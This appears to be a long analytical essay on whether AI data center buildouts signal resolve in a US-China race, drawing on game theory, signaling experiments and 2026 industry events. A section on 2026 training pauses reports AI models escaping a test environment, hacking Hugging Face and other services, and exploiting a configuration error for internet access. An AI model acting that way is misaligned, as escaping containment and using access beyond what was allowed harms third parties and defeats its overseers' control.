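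Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, would be a trust dilemma, in which both states should prefer mutual restraint and each would race only if it expected the other to. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, they argue, racing defeats its own purpose, because rivals might fight to prevent the advantage, the developer would have little time to learn to control the system, and whoever did control it could overpower the country's democratic institutions.

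In their main example, construction would have to make a rival about 89 percent sure that the state will race before the rival joined in. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If the rival puts the chance that the state will hold back at *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* to the rival and racing is worth 1 + *q*. The rival therefore holds back as long as *q* is above one ninth.

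Another of their examples suggests a much lower threshold. A government sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. It would have held back if it had put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5 percent. In this example, a modest rise in suspicion can start a race without any proof of Chinese resolve.

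A rival's response also depends on how dangerous the race is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

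In one version, a company's own development raises its profits at a rate of up to 2, its competitor's development lowers them at a rate of up to 1, and safety research advances at half the companies' top speed. Slowing to the speed of safety research reduces a company's profit growth by 0.5 if both companies do it and by 1 if only one does. The outcome depends on how these losses compare with the rate of disaster that racing brings.

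- Below 0.5, the companies race and cannot sustain a lasting joint slowdown.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they can settle into either joint racing or joint restraint, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, the leading company gains by slowing down for a while even if its competitor never does.

Proof of resolve does the most harm in the middle range, where it can start a race between rivals that would otherwise all hold back. In one example from that range, a leader whose competitor always races earns about 1.5 percent less if it slows down until the competitor catches up than if it keeps racing.

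Fudenberg and Koh also show that a threat to race can support restraint. Each company stays at the slower speed because the other would race forever after any breach. This works less well if companies can hide new systems for a long time, because a cheater then gains a larger lead before the other responds. The threat is useful only because it is conditional. A fully resolved state might still prefer a joint slowdown, but rivals can't tell from a huge data center whether its owner would ever agree to one.

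### Two ways to respond

Governments also choose how much to build. Suppose a rival builds 10 units of capacity plus half of whatever the state builds. When the state goes from 40 units to 60, the rival goes from 30 to 40. Economists call the two countries' building *strategic complements*, because when one side builds more, the other wants to build more too. If the rival instead builds 50 units minus half of what the state builds, the same increase cuts the rival's building from 30 units to 20, and the two countries' building is a case of *strategic substitutes*.

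The state may then respond in turn. In the next table, the state follows the same kind of rule as the rival, but builds 20 more units than before at any level of rival building.

| | Before | After the rival's first response | After both finish adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements** | State 40, rival 30 | State 60, rival 40 | State 67, rival 43 |
| **Substitutes** | State 40, rival 30 | State 60, rival 20 | State 67, rival 17 |

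The state ends up with the same capacity either way, but its lead grows from 10 to about 23 with complements and to 50 with substitutes.

This difference can decide whether the extra building was worth the money. Suppose the state cares only about its lead, each unit of lead is worth 1, and each unit of capacity costs 0.75. The extra 20 units cost 15. If the rival did not respond, the lead would grow by 20, for a net gain of 5. After the rival's first response, the lead has grown by 30 with substitutes, for a net gain of 15, but by only 10 with complements, for a net loss of 5. A state should build more than it otherwise would when it faces substitutes and less when it faces complements.

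Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, worked this out for companies and named the strategies. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a short teaching page, illustrates them with the electronics company Philips, which had to decide in 1982 whether to build a compact disc plant in the United States. If a large plant would make its competitor Sony back off, Philips should build one (the "top dog" strategy). If the plant would instead make Sony more aggressive, Philips should hold off (the "puppy dog" strategy).

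| | Competitor matches aggression (complements) | Competitor gives way to it (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment makes its owner more aggressive** | Invest less: puppy dog | Invest more: top dog |
| **Investment makes its owner less aggressive** | Invest more: fat cat | Invest less: lean and hungry look |

A data center that earns a return only while its owner keeps racing makes the owner more aggressive. A data center committed for years to serving hospitals and banks might do the opposite, because it leaves its owner less money and power for frontier training. If a rival matches whatever it sees, a state could therefore gain by building many data centers committed to customers like these and few that earn a return only in a race.

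Dixit's established firm built extra capacity to keep a competitor out of the market. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) observed that earlier studies always emphasized excess capacity because they looked at the total profits of companies that had not yet entered. A competitor already in the market decides instead whether a little more output would be profitable. With complements, they found, companies do better to underinvest in fixed costs. China already has AI companies and data centers, so the United States is much like a firm with an established competitor, and the case for overbuilding to keep China out does not automatically apply.

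Von Ungern-Sternberg (1999) also showed, in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*, that this division does not hold if the investment directly changes how the competitor responds. Data centers may well have this effect. Large orders for gas turbines can leave fewer for a rival to buy, whereas published research from an American data center may help Chinese developers do more with the computers they have.

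Whether a rival matches a buildout or backs off depends partly on the stakes. Baliga and Sjöström (2020) found in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that actions in their bargaining game are complements if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to deter China by building, because a common argument for racing is that the first country to develop superintelligence will dominate the others. If China believes that, it has more reason to match the buildout. Fear of an AI disaster gives it less reason to, because a race then looks more dangerous.

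In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add a third party with extreme views who sends a public message to two players. A hawkish extremist can make both players more hawkish and leave them worse off if their actions are strategic complements, meaning that each player's aggression encourages the other's, but has no effect if the actions are strategic substitutes. An executive who boasts that his data centers will crush China could therefore help start a race that neither government wanted, even if he never finishes building them.

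### The security dilemma

A state can alarm its rival without meaning to. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and those states respond with similar steps. Jervis, who distinguished signals from indices, also contrasted two accounts of how such rivalries go wrong.

In the *spiral model*, both states mainly want security. Each knows its own weapons are defensive, assumes the other knows this too, and concludes that the other must be hostile if it keeps arming. Firmness makes matters worse, and concessions can help. In the *deterrence model*, one state wants to expand and attacks because it doubts its opponent's resolve. Firmness prevents the conflict, and concessions invite it.

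Both models can explain the same event. If Washington encouraged a new round of construction and Beijing responded with its own, a believer in the spiral model would say that Beijing was frightened and that Washington should reassure it, while a believer in the deterrence model would say that Washington had not yet shown enough resolve and should build more. An official who always chose the deterrence explanation could never find out that he was wrong, because he would see every Chinese response as a reason to keep building.

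AI makes this harder because a rival often cannot tell what a data center is for. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, since the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are nearly indistinguishable. They are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, because a superintelligence project would currently need the largest data centers, which other countries could easily observe. The same visibility that alarms a rival would then let it check whether a state had kept a promise not to build one.

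### Why resolve does not reassure

A rival that believes a state will never slow down still has to guess what the state wants to do with its lead. Patell and Guest show why the rival cannot learn this from the state's spending. In their adaptation of Fearon's model, a state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. An *aggressive* state would use that advantage to threaten its rival's survival, and a *restrained* state would not. The rival does not know which type it faces and can either wait or start a preventive conflict.

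Suppose each side would lose 10 in a conflict, and an aggressive state would gain 50 by using its advantage. The state can persuade its rival to wait by paying a sunk cost. If it doesn't, the rival attacks.

- A restrained state avoids a loss of 10, so it would pay up to 10.
- An aggressive state avoids the same loss and also gains 50, so it would pay up to 60.

An aggressive state, the type that the rival fears, is willing to pay more than a restrained one. It will match any price the restrained state is willing to pay, so the rival learns nothing. In the earlier example about resolve, by contrast, the state trying to prove its type was willing to pay more. A resolved state would pay up to 80 and an unresolved one only 60, so a price between the two could separate them.

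Patell and Guest do not apply this argument to data centers, but if anything it is stronger there, because a data center also brings the feared advantage closer. According to Patell and Guest, a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten others. Suppose the rival puts the chance of the first at 50 percent, the second at 40 percent if the first is true, and the third at 50 percent if both are true. The chance of all three is then 10 percent. If a visible buildout raises the second estimate to 80 percent, the overall chance doubles to 20 percent, even though the rival thinks no worse of American intentions. Patell and Guest warn that governments with such fears might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up.

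Tying hands works better than sinking costs in the model, because a penalty of at least 50 would stop even an aggressive state from misusing its advantage. But a later government might not care about the penalty. A rival that would lose 100 if the state used its advantage, and 10 in a preventive conflict, will wait only if it puts the chance of such a government at 10 percent or less.

### Rivals that cannot keep up

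The main reply from the deterrence side is that a rival may want to match a buildout but be unable to. Suppose a rival wants to build 10 units plus half of what the state builds, but has enough chips, power and money for only 35. When the state goes from 40 units to 60, the rival goes from 30 to 35 instead of 40. The rival can't respond to anything the state builds beyond 50, so the state could gain a large lead even though the rival wants to build more whenever the state does.

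Some evidence suggests that China faces such limits. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes the Chinese buildout as a fraction of the size of the American one. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he also puts Chinese chips one to two generations behind the most advanced Western ones. But by his account, China adds more electricity generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

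These limits may not last. Graylin argues that denying American chips to China speeds up the development of Chinese ones. If he is right, pressure on a rival increases how much it can later build. His essay argues for narrower export controls and does not estimate how quickly this would happen.

A lead in data centers also does not necessarily produce an equal lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival could steal an American project's research and trained models at little cost. Graylin writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, while Washington was tightening its export controls.

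Even a rival that cannot match the buildout has not been persuaded to slow down. In the example, it keeps racing with 35 units. Shortages of chips or money are therefore evidence that the United States could win a race, but not that its data centers would persuade China to leave it. A state that falls behind might also try to sabotage its rival's projects.

### What would tell the two rules apart

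Parallel growth in the two countries would not show that their building is complementary. Suppose it is a substitute, so that each country builds less when the other builds more, other things equal. The state starts with 40 units and the rival with 30. A technical breakthrough then makes AI more valuable to both, and each wants 15 more units than before at any given level of building by the other. After they adjust to each other, both have grown, the state to 50 units and the rival to 40.

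A better test would be a change in American construction unrelated to China or the value of AI. The pauses that the incoming governors of Texas and Ohio have promised could provide one. If a pause cut American building from 60 units to 40, a rival following the first rule would go from 40 to 30, while a rival following the second would go from 20 to 30. If Beijing did not change its plans, that would suggest it isn't responding to American construction, which fits Graylin's view that China is concentrating on the practical use of AI and is not running the same race.

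Chinese building would have to be compared with what Beijing had planned before it heard of the pause. New orders and budgets would be more useful evidence than finished buildings, which take years. Beijing would also need to believe that the pause would last and that developers would not move to other states. Even then, Chinese building might increase only because cancelled American projects had freed up turbines that Chinese developers were waiting for.

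A voluntary slowdown by Washington would be a less useful test, because if Beijing then cut back, it might be responding either to the smaller number of American computers or to the news that Washington was willing to stop.

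## Does a finished data center bind its owner to keep racing?

If Washington and Beijing are rational, the money they have already spent on data centers should not stop them from slowing down. It is a sunk cost, which they cannot recover whether they race or slow down.

Past spending can still affect the owner's choices indirectly, because it leaves a building full of chips that can earn money. How strongly this binds the owner depends on how much of that income would disappear if frontier training stopped.

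### What the chips could earn instead

In the running example, an unresolved state facing a determined rival gets −30 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A data center that returns 50 only if the state keeps racing raises the value of racing to 20, so the state races. This assumes the chips are useless once frontier training stops. If they could then earn 40 from ordinary customers, slowing down would be worth 40 and racing still 20, so the state would slow down.

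| Income from ordinary customers if frontier training stops | Return that only racing provides | Value of racing | Value of slowing down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 0 | Race |
| 15 | 35 | 20 | 15 | Race |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 40 | Slow down |

Only the return in the second column can bind the owner. Racing costs this state 30, so it keeps racing only if that brings in at least 30 more than the alternative use would. The total return is 50 in every row.

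A private company might choose differently from its government because the company collects the 50 or the 40 but bears little of the 30 that the race costs the country. In the last row, it would therefore rather keep training. The government could remove this preference by paying the company 10, much less than the 30 the country would save.

Real chips seem fairly easy to reuse. Nvidia, the leading supplier of chips for training, also supplied the "vast majority" of the chips OpenAI used for *inference* (running a finished model to answer users), according to Mediafax's *OpenAI „îi întoarce spatele” lui Nvidia?*, a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting from early 2026. Reuters' sources said OpenAI found some of this hardware too slow for certain jobs, especially writing code. Chips spend relatively more time fetching data from memory during inference than during training, and most Nvidia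 chips keep that memory outside the processor, which causes delays. But OpenAI wanted alternative hardware to eventually cover only about 10 percent of its inference needs.

Reusing training chips to serve users may become less profitable as companies develop specialized chips. OpenAI's finance chief wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) that training a frontier model and running a fast, interactive agent "place different demands on infrastructure". In the company's tests, its first inference chip, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per watt at its peak as the commercial systems it was compared with. If independent tests confirm this, an owner with a limited power supply will earn less by serving users on old training chips than a competitor with the new ones, though it might still cover its costs.

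The income from customers also depends on who else stops training. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers told The Information some AI startups had more servers than they could use, so a market for spare capacity exists. But if every American developer stopped frontier training at once, the freed chips would flood this market and rents would fall. A site that could earn 40 if it alone stopped training might then earn only 15, and at that income the state in the table races.

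Competition between models, however, gives a data center's owner a reason to keep racing. If one company stopped improving its models and its rivals did not, many of its customers would leave. They would have less reason to leave if every company stopped, though American customers could still switch to a Chinese model if China kept racing. A data center therefore probably gives its owner the most reason to race when the rival is racing too. This supports the argument that investment can create resolve, because the rival has to believe that the state would keep going even if the rival did. It also means that the data center would be less of an obstacle to a slowdown that both countries joined.

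### Running costs, aging chips and debt

Once a data center exists, its owner has a strong reason to keep it running. The cloud company Nebius estimates that 5 gigawatts of capacity would take about $250 billion in financing, according to Hindustan Times, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run one gigawatt around the clock for a year costs about $610 million, a little more than 1 percent of the $50 billion. Staff and repairs cost extra, but a site that was a mistake to build can easily be worth running. For example, if a site cost 70 to build, costs 20 to run and brings in 60, the owner loses 30 overall but is still 40 better off running it than leaving it idle, because the 70 has already been spent.

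Closing a military base can save its owner a lot relative to the investment in it. Quek estimates that one American nuclear base in Europe costs about $260 million a year to maintain, compared with $384 million in total for the special infrastructure that holds the weapons. Closing a data center saves much less relative to the investment, which gives its owner a reason to keep the chips busy. But serving hospitals and banks would do that just as well as training a frontier model.

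Staying at the frontier costs far more than electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If computing prices did not change, a site that could handle a whole frontier training run this year might therefore provide only between two sevenths and a half of the computing needed for next year's run. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, so they expect the chips to be useful well after better ones are available.

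As a result, a finished data center binds its owner less each year. Take the second row of the table, where racing is worth 20 and slowing down is worth 15. A few years later, the aging chips might add only 35 to the value of racing instead of 50, while income from customers has fallen only from 15 to 12. Racing is then worth 5 and slowing down 12, so the state does better to slow down unless it buys new chips. Resale could bring that point forward. If somebody would pay 25 for the chips today, the state would do better to sell them and slow down now. But resale prices fluctuate, and a government might forbid sales to the rival that would pay the most.

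The company training models on the chips may also not own them. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* that more than a year after Stargate's launch, OpenAI still owned no data centers outright and bought capacity from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Oracle owns the chips in Abilene, and as long as OpenAI pays, it has little reason to care whether they are used to train models or to answer users.

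Rent or interest that OpenAI owes whether or not it races gives it a reason to race only if it could not pay otherwise. In the last row of the table, the data center earns 50 if the owner races and 40 if it slows down. The owner could afford payments of 35 either way, so they would not affect its choice. Payments of 45 would leave it 5 short if it slowed down. If a default then did another 25 of damage, slowing down would be worth 15, and the owner would race. The lender could prevent the default by forgiving the missing 5, which is less than most lenders would lose in a bankruptcy. Debt therefore binds an owner most tightly when the owner has many lenders who cannot agree on new terms.

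People sometimes continue a project because they have already spent money on it, though they should ignore sunk costs. Psychologists call this the *sunk-cost fallacy*, and reluctance to accept a loss can make it worse. Suppose an official whose data center has lost 70 can either stop or spend another 10 for a one-in-ten chance of recovering all 80. He should stop, because the gamble would raise his average loss to 72. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, even if they would refuse a similar gamble over gains.

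This temptation is weaker when the data center has another use, because the official can point to its paying customers and call it a success. It may also disappear when he leaves office, because a successor who never approved the project can blame the loss on him.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some frontier training in 2026, although they had access to some of the world's largest data centers. Both were responding to incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems.

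In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had halted some *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that this run had restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

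Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a similar pause on August 31. The company had stopped using higher-risk training environments for unreleased models. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it also stopped using its frontier models internally, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

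| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| **OpenAI, summer** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks for most; some were still paused on August 31 |
| **OpenAI, September** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 |

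OpenAI built its GPT-6 Astra model with more than 100,000 chips at Stargate's best-known site, in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and some of the training that it paused in the summer was for Astra. Having the chips did not force the company to use them for training, the purpose that mattered most in a race.

Neither company has published how much of its hardware stood idle. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), other research and work on customer products also continued. It gave safety and alignment research priority when it moved work to more secure systems. It also devoted more computing to studying how its models reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). New monitoring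 used computing equal to about 20 percent of the inference it covered. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed research environments. All of this work could use capacity that the pauses freed, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it used all of that capacity.

Even if the chips had been idle, a short pause would have cost little compared with the buildout. At $50 billion per gigawatt and a life of five years, an idle gigawatt loses about $27 million of its value a day, or about $300 million over 11 days. This overstates the loss, because buildings and power lines last much longer than chips. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the delays may have hurt more than the lost use of the chips. A full year idle would cost $10 billion per gigawatt. The pauses show that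 companies can stop for a few weeks, but they are weak evidence of whether those companies would accept a slowdown lasting years.

The pauses were also partial, as the essay *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* points out. According to the essay, Anthropic's halt to risky training environments was more important than its pause in cybersecurity tests, and probably much more expensive. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, around the same time, but the essay says its training had probably finished earlier. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that its safeguards were ready. A company fully determined to win might have paused in the same way, since another escaped model could have delayed it far longer than the pause did.

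Stopping reinforcement learning does not stop all progress, because researchers can use existing models to develop the next ones. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. Friar reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by humans in the company's research organization. The September pause was closer to a real slowdown than the summer ones because it also covered internal use of the frontier models.

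OpenAI resumed training after 11 days partly because it still had its chips. A rival that agreed to a joint slowdown would worry that a state with finished data centers could resume before the rival had time to react. A finished data center therefore makes a broken agreement more dangerous, even if it doesn't make its owner race. To convince its rival that it meant to stop, a state might have to dismantle some capacity or commit it to other customers for years.

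All of these decisions were made by companies, so they are weak evidence about Washington. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The government did not order the delay and does not appear to have tried to prevent it, although an administration that wanted the race to continue at any cost would have had a reason to object.

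Promises to pause did not reliably predict what the companies did. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models it could not control. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, then paused some training that summer anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that market pressure would help decide how long such efforts last. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. This would ease the pressure because no company would lose customers to a competitor that carried on.

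### Empty data centers in China

Evidence from China also suggests that a finished data center need not bind its owner. In 2025, press reports described many of the country's newly built AI data centers as empty or barely used. Local governments and investors had built them and bought chips without finding enough customers. An official who wanted to slow AI development would have had little or no computing to shut down at these sites, and few, if any, users would have lost service.

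These reports are too old to describe the end of 2026. Demand for AI computing has grown a great deal since then, and some of the empty sites may have filled up. The national network in Beijing's draft plan would make it easier to send work from busy cities to sites with room. If the network succeeded, Chinese data centers would earn more from ordinary customers. In the example, that extra income would make slowing down more attractive, even though an American observer would see only that more Chinese chips were in use.

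Empty sites could also alarm a rival, because a data center without customers is free for frontier training if its chips are good enough and the builder can connect enough of them in one place. Many small sites far apart would be of limited use for a single large training run, so counting China's idle chips would overstate how quickly Beijing could speed up.

### Would a slowdown hurt the economy too much?

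A government might be unwilling to slow down even if each data center could find other customers. Investors have valued AI companies, and lenders have financed data centers, on the assumption that the companies' models will keep improving. If an order to stop frontier training caused a financial crisis, the damage would count against slowing down. In the last row of the table, slowing down is worth 20 more to the state than racing, so the state would race if a crisis lowered the value of slowing down by more than 20.

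Some of the debt is already fragile. Woodward and Rogoyski say few other industries would tolerate the ratio of debt to income at most frontier AI companies. In one week of October 2026, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave lost almost a quarter of their value, and one of its bonds fell to a price at which investors see a serious risk of default. A $1.1 billion bond linked to a data center site in Virginia lost about 5 percent of its value within three weeks of going on sale.

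Companies were still racing, however, when investors worried about borrowing costs and late construction, and when shareholders in Alphabet and Amazon objected to how much those companies were spending. A slowdown that let companies buy fewer new chips might relieve some of this pressure. According to Tangermann, OpenAI had already cut the amount it planned to spend on computing by the end of the decade from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion. Later in 2026, investors were still discussing valuations above $1 trillion. Investors can evidently accept a smaller buildout when a company chooses it gradually, but they might react much worse to a sudden government order.

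The argument from economic growth applies more to building data centers than to owning finished ones. Investment adds to growth only when it rises. If the four largest American builders spent $730 billion in each of two years, their spending would add nothing to growth in the second. If it then fell to $500 billion, the $230 billion drop would be less than 1 percent of an economy of around $30 trillion, and foreign chip factories would bear part of it. The loss would still be painful for one industry, falling share prices could make it larger, and a president facing an election might well consider it too large.

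A government could try to limit the damage by restricting frontier training while letting companies build data centers for other customers. Construction workers and turbine makers would keep their jobs, and OpenAI's billion weekly users would keep the models they already have. Investors who had paid for future models would have the most to lose. They are influential, but a narrower group than everyone who benefits from AI. This plan would work less well if demand for new data centers depended on better models, as many investors believe it does.

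The US government has already been willing to impose losses on a leading AI company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The scale of the data center buildout did not stop the government from reducing the company's income when it thought national security was at stake. However, the order restricted only who could use the models, so Anthropic remained free to train better ones.

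## How receivers read costly signals in experiments and past arms races

A rival government usually cannot tell how strongly a data center commits its owner, because that depends on private contracts and on what the chips could earn elsewhere. In theory, it judges the owner's resolve by estimating how often an unresolved state would have spent the same amount. People in experiments often don't seem to reason this way, and governments facing a rival's buildup have not always done so either, as responses to the German navy before 1914 and the American missile defense program of the 1980s show.

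### Testing the four costs

In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone read about two countries, X and Z, that claim the same territory. X threatens war if Z does not withdraw. Each person read about only one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Quek's supplement gives the wording, which followed the definitions of the four costs.

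Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The averages below come from the November 2020 manuscript, which predates the published article by two months. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed between costless and high-cost threats if the cost made no difference.

| Kind of cost | Costless | Low cost | High cost | High minus costless | Probability |
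|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 | Below 0.001 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 | 0.035 |
| **Installment** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 | 0.147 |
| **Reducible** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 | Below 0.001 |

In the abstract of the published article, Quek concludes that every kind of cost can improve credibility when it is high. This overstates the evidence for installment costs, because a high installment cost did better than a low one (p = 0.040) but not reliably better than no cost. The tied-hands result is also less secure than it looks, because Quek made twelve such comparisons, and about one in twenty would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance if costs had no effect.

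The weak result for installments suggests that multi-year pledges are weak signals of resolve. Respondents read that X "will pay", with no hint that it might stop, and still weren't much impressed. A rival that knows sponsors can cancel most of a $500 billion plan has a further reason for doubt, which the experiment left out.

Reducible costs were by far the most effective signal, and they resemble capacity that pays back only if its owner keeps racing. But Quek tested an extreme case, in which X recovers the whole cost by following through and none of it by backing down. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data center, ordinary customers repaid $6 billion whatever the state did, and only $2 billion depended on racing. The experiment supports treating the $2 billion as a strong signal, but not the $6 billion.

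Average scores for costless threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on the wording, even though the cost was zero in every case. That spread of 1.34 is larger than the whole effect of a high sunk cost. Perhaps respondents who read that X would pay "if X does NOT fulfill its threat" took the sentence as a hint of determination even when the sum was zero. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows. The way officials describe a project may also affect its credibility separately from what it costs.

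For three of the four kinds of signal, a low cost scored slightly below no cost. None of these gaps was statistically significant, but they fit Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Respondents could see the whole scale, so they knew when X had incurred a cost of only 2 out of a possible 10. Someone looking at a real data center rarely knows how much more the state could have afforded.

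### Costs that receivers overlook

Quek's survey measured what people believed about a threat. In his earlier experiments, reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016), participants played the two sides of a deterrence game for money, some over the internet and some in a laboratory at MIT. He randomly assigned the senders high or low resolve, and the receivers could not see which they had.

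Much as the theory predicts, senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs. But receivers were no more likely to yield when the sender had paid. Of the receivers who got a threat that cost the sender nothing, 51 percent yielded in the internet version and 56 percent in the laboratory.

The sunk cost in these games was 2 on the same scale from 0 to 10, and a cost of 2 did not raise credibility in the later survey either. The two results are therefore consistent, and receivers might have yielded more often to a cost of 10. The earlier result is still troubling for the theory because Quek designed the game so that, with rational players, only resolved senders would pay the 2. Receivers who worked through the incentives should have found that payment as convincing as any larger one.

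Receivers may have looked at the size of the cost rather than at who would be willing to bear it. If governments do the same, they will be too impressed by a $300 billion contract that customers are expected to repay, and not impressed enough by a much smaller subsidy for a site that no company would build. Neither study tested this directly, because neither included a cost that a third party repaid.

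In the experiment in Bradley's *Real-effort and Communication* (2024), some promises took more effort to make than others. Recipients trusted the higher-effort promises more often, although the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not say they thought those promises were more reliable.

Bradley's paper is a working paper about promises between strangers, which are very different from threats between governments. It still gives us reason to be cautious about judging the effect of American data centers from what Chinese officials write about them, because an official might sincerely dismiss Stargate as hype and approve a larger budget anyway.

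### Politicians as receivers

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on decision makers from Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and members of the public. In both groups, sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved respondents thought a country was. The politicians' responses are useful here because politicians make foreign policy decisions, whereas American adults surveyed online do not decide how China responds to a data center.

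This is more favorable to the theory than the results of Quek's games, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. Survey respondents report a judgment and lose nothing if it is wrong, while receivers in Quek's games had to choose whether to give way. A person can find a threat somewhat more credible and still make the same choice, particularly if she was already leaning toward it.

The Israeli politicians also read signals quite differently from one another, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy but not on their military or political experience. For a state hoping to influence Beijing, this means that a change of personnel there might undo years of costly signaling, and that experienced officials will not necessarily read signals correctly.

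Israel's politicians are used to territorial disputes and threats of war. An AI race involves no territory to withdraw from, and much of the spending comes without a threat. Officials who know how to interpret a military mobilization may not have an established way to interpret a power plant in Texas. The experiments are therefore more useful for understanding human judgment in general, such as the tendency to neglect small but informative costs, than for predicting how strongly rivals will read a particular buildout as a sign of resolve.

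### Hostile acts are easier to believe

The political scientist Seok Joon Kim found in 2022 that Americans more readily treat a foreign country's hostile acts as credible signals than its conciliatory ones. Psychologists use the term *negativity bias* for the general tendency to give bad news more weight than good.

If a rival gives too little weight to restraint, even a small bias adds up over years. Suppose a year of heavy construction should multiply the rival's odds that the state is resolved by 1.5, and a year of restraint should divide them by 1.5. A rival that starts at even odds and sees five years of each should end where it began, at 50 percent. If it divides by only 1.2 after each year of restraint, it ends at about 75 percent. Construction would then be a more effective signal than the theory suggests, and a state that later wanted to slow down would find it harder to convince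 anyone that it would.

Some of this asymmetry may be reasonable. Yoder argues that high resolve is easier to signal than good intentions, even between rational states. Restraint leaves a state open to exploitation, so even a well-intentioned state may hesitate to show it. Growing power widens the gap. A rising state might behave well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so, but its threats become more believable because it will be better able to fight later. Each new data center could therefore make a state seem more resolved while making it harder for the state to convince rivals that it is harmless.

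*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested reassurance in a laboratory. The experiment follows a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which each of two players is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. The players choose twice whether to cooperate, and the stakes can differ between rounds.

| Player's payoff | Benign | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2 | 1 |
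| **Only the player defects** | 1 | 2 |
| **Both defect** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only the player cooperates** | −1 | −1 |

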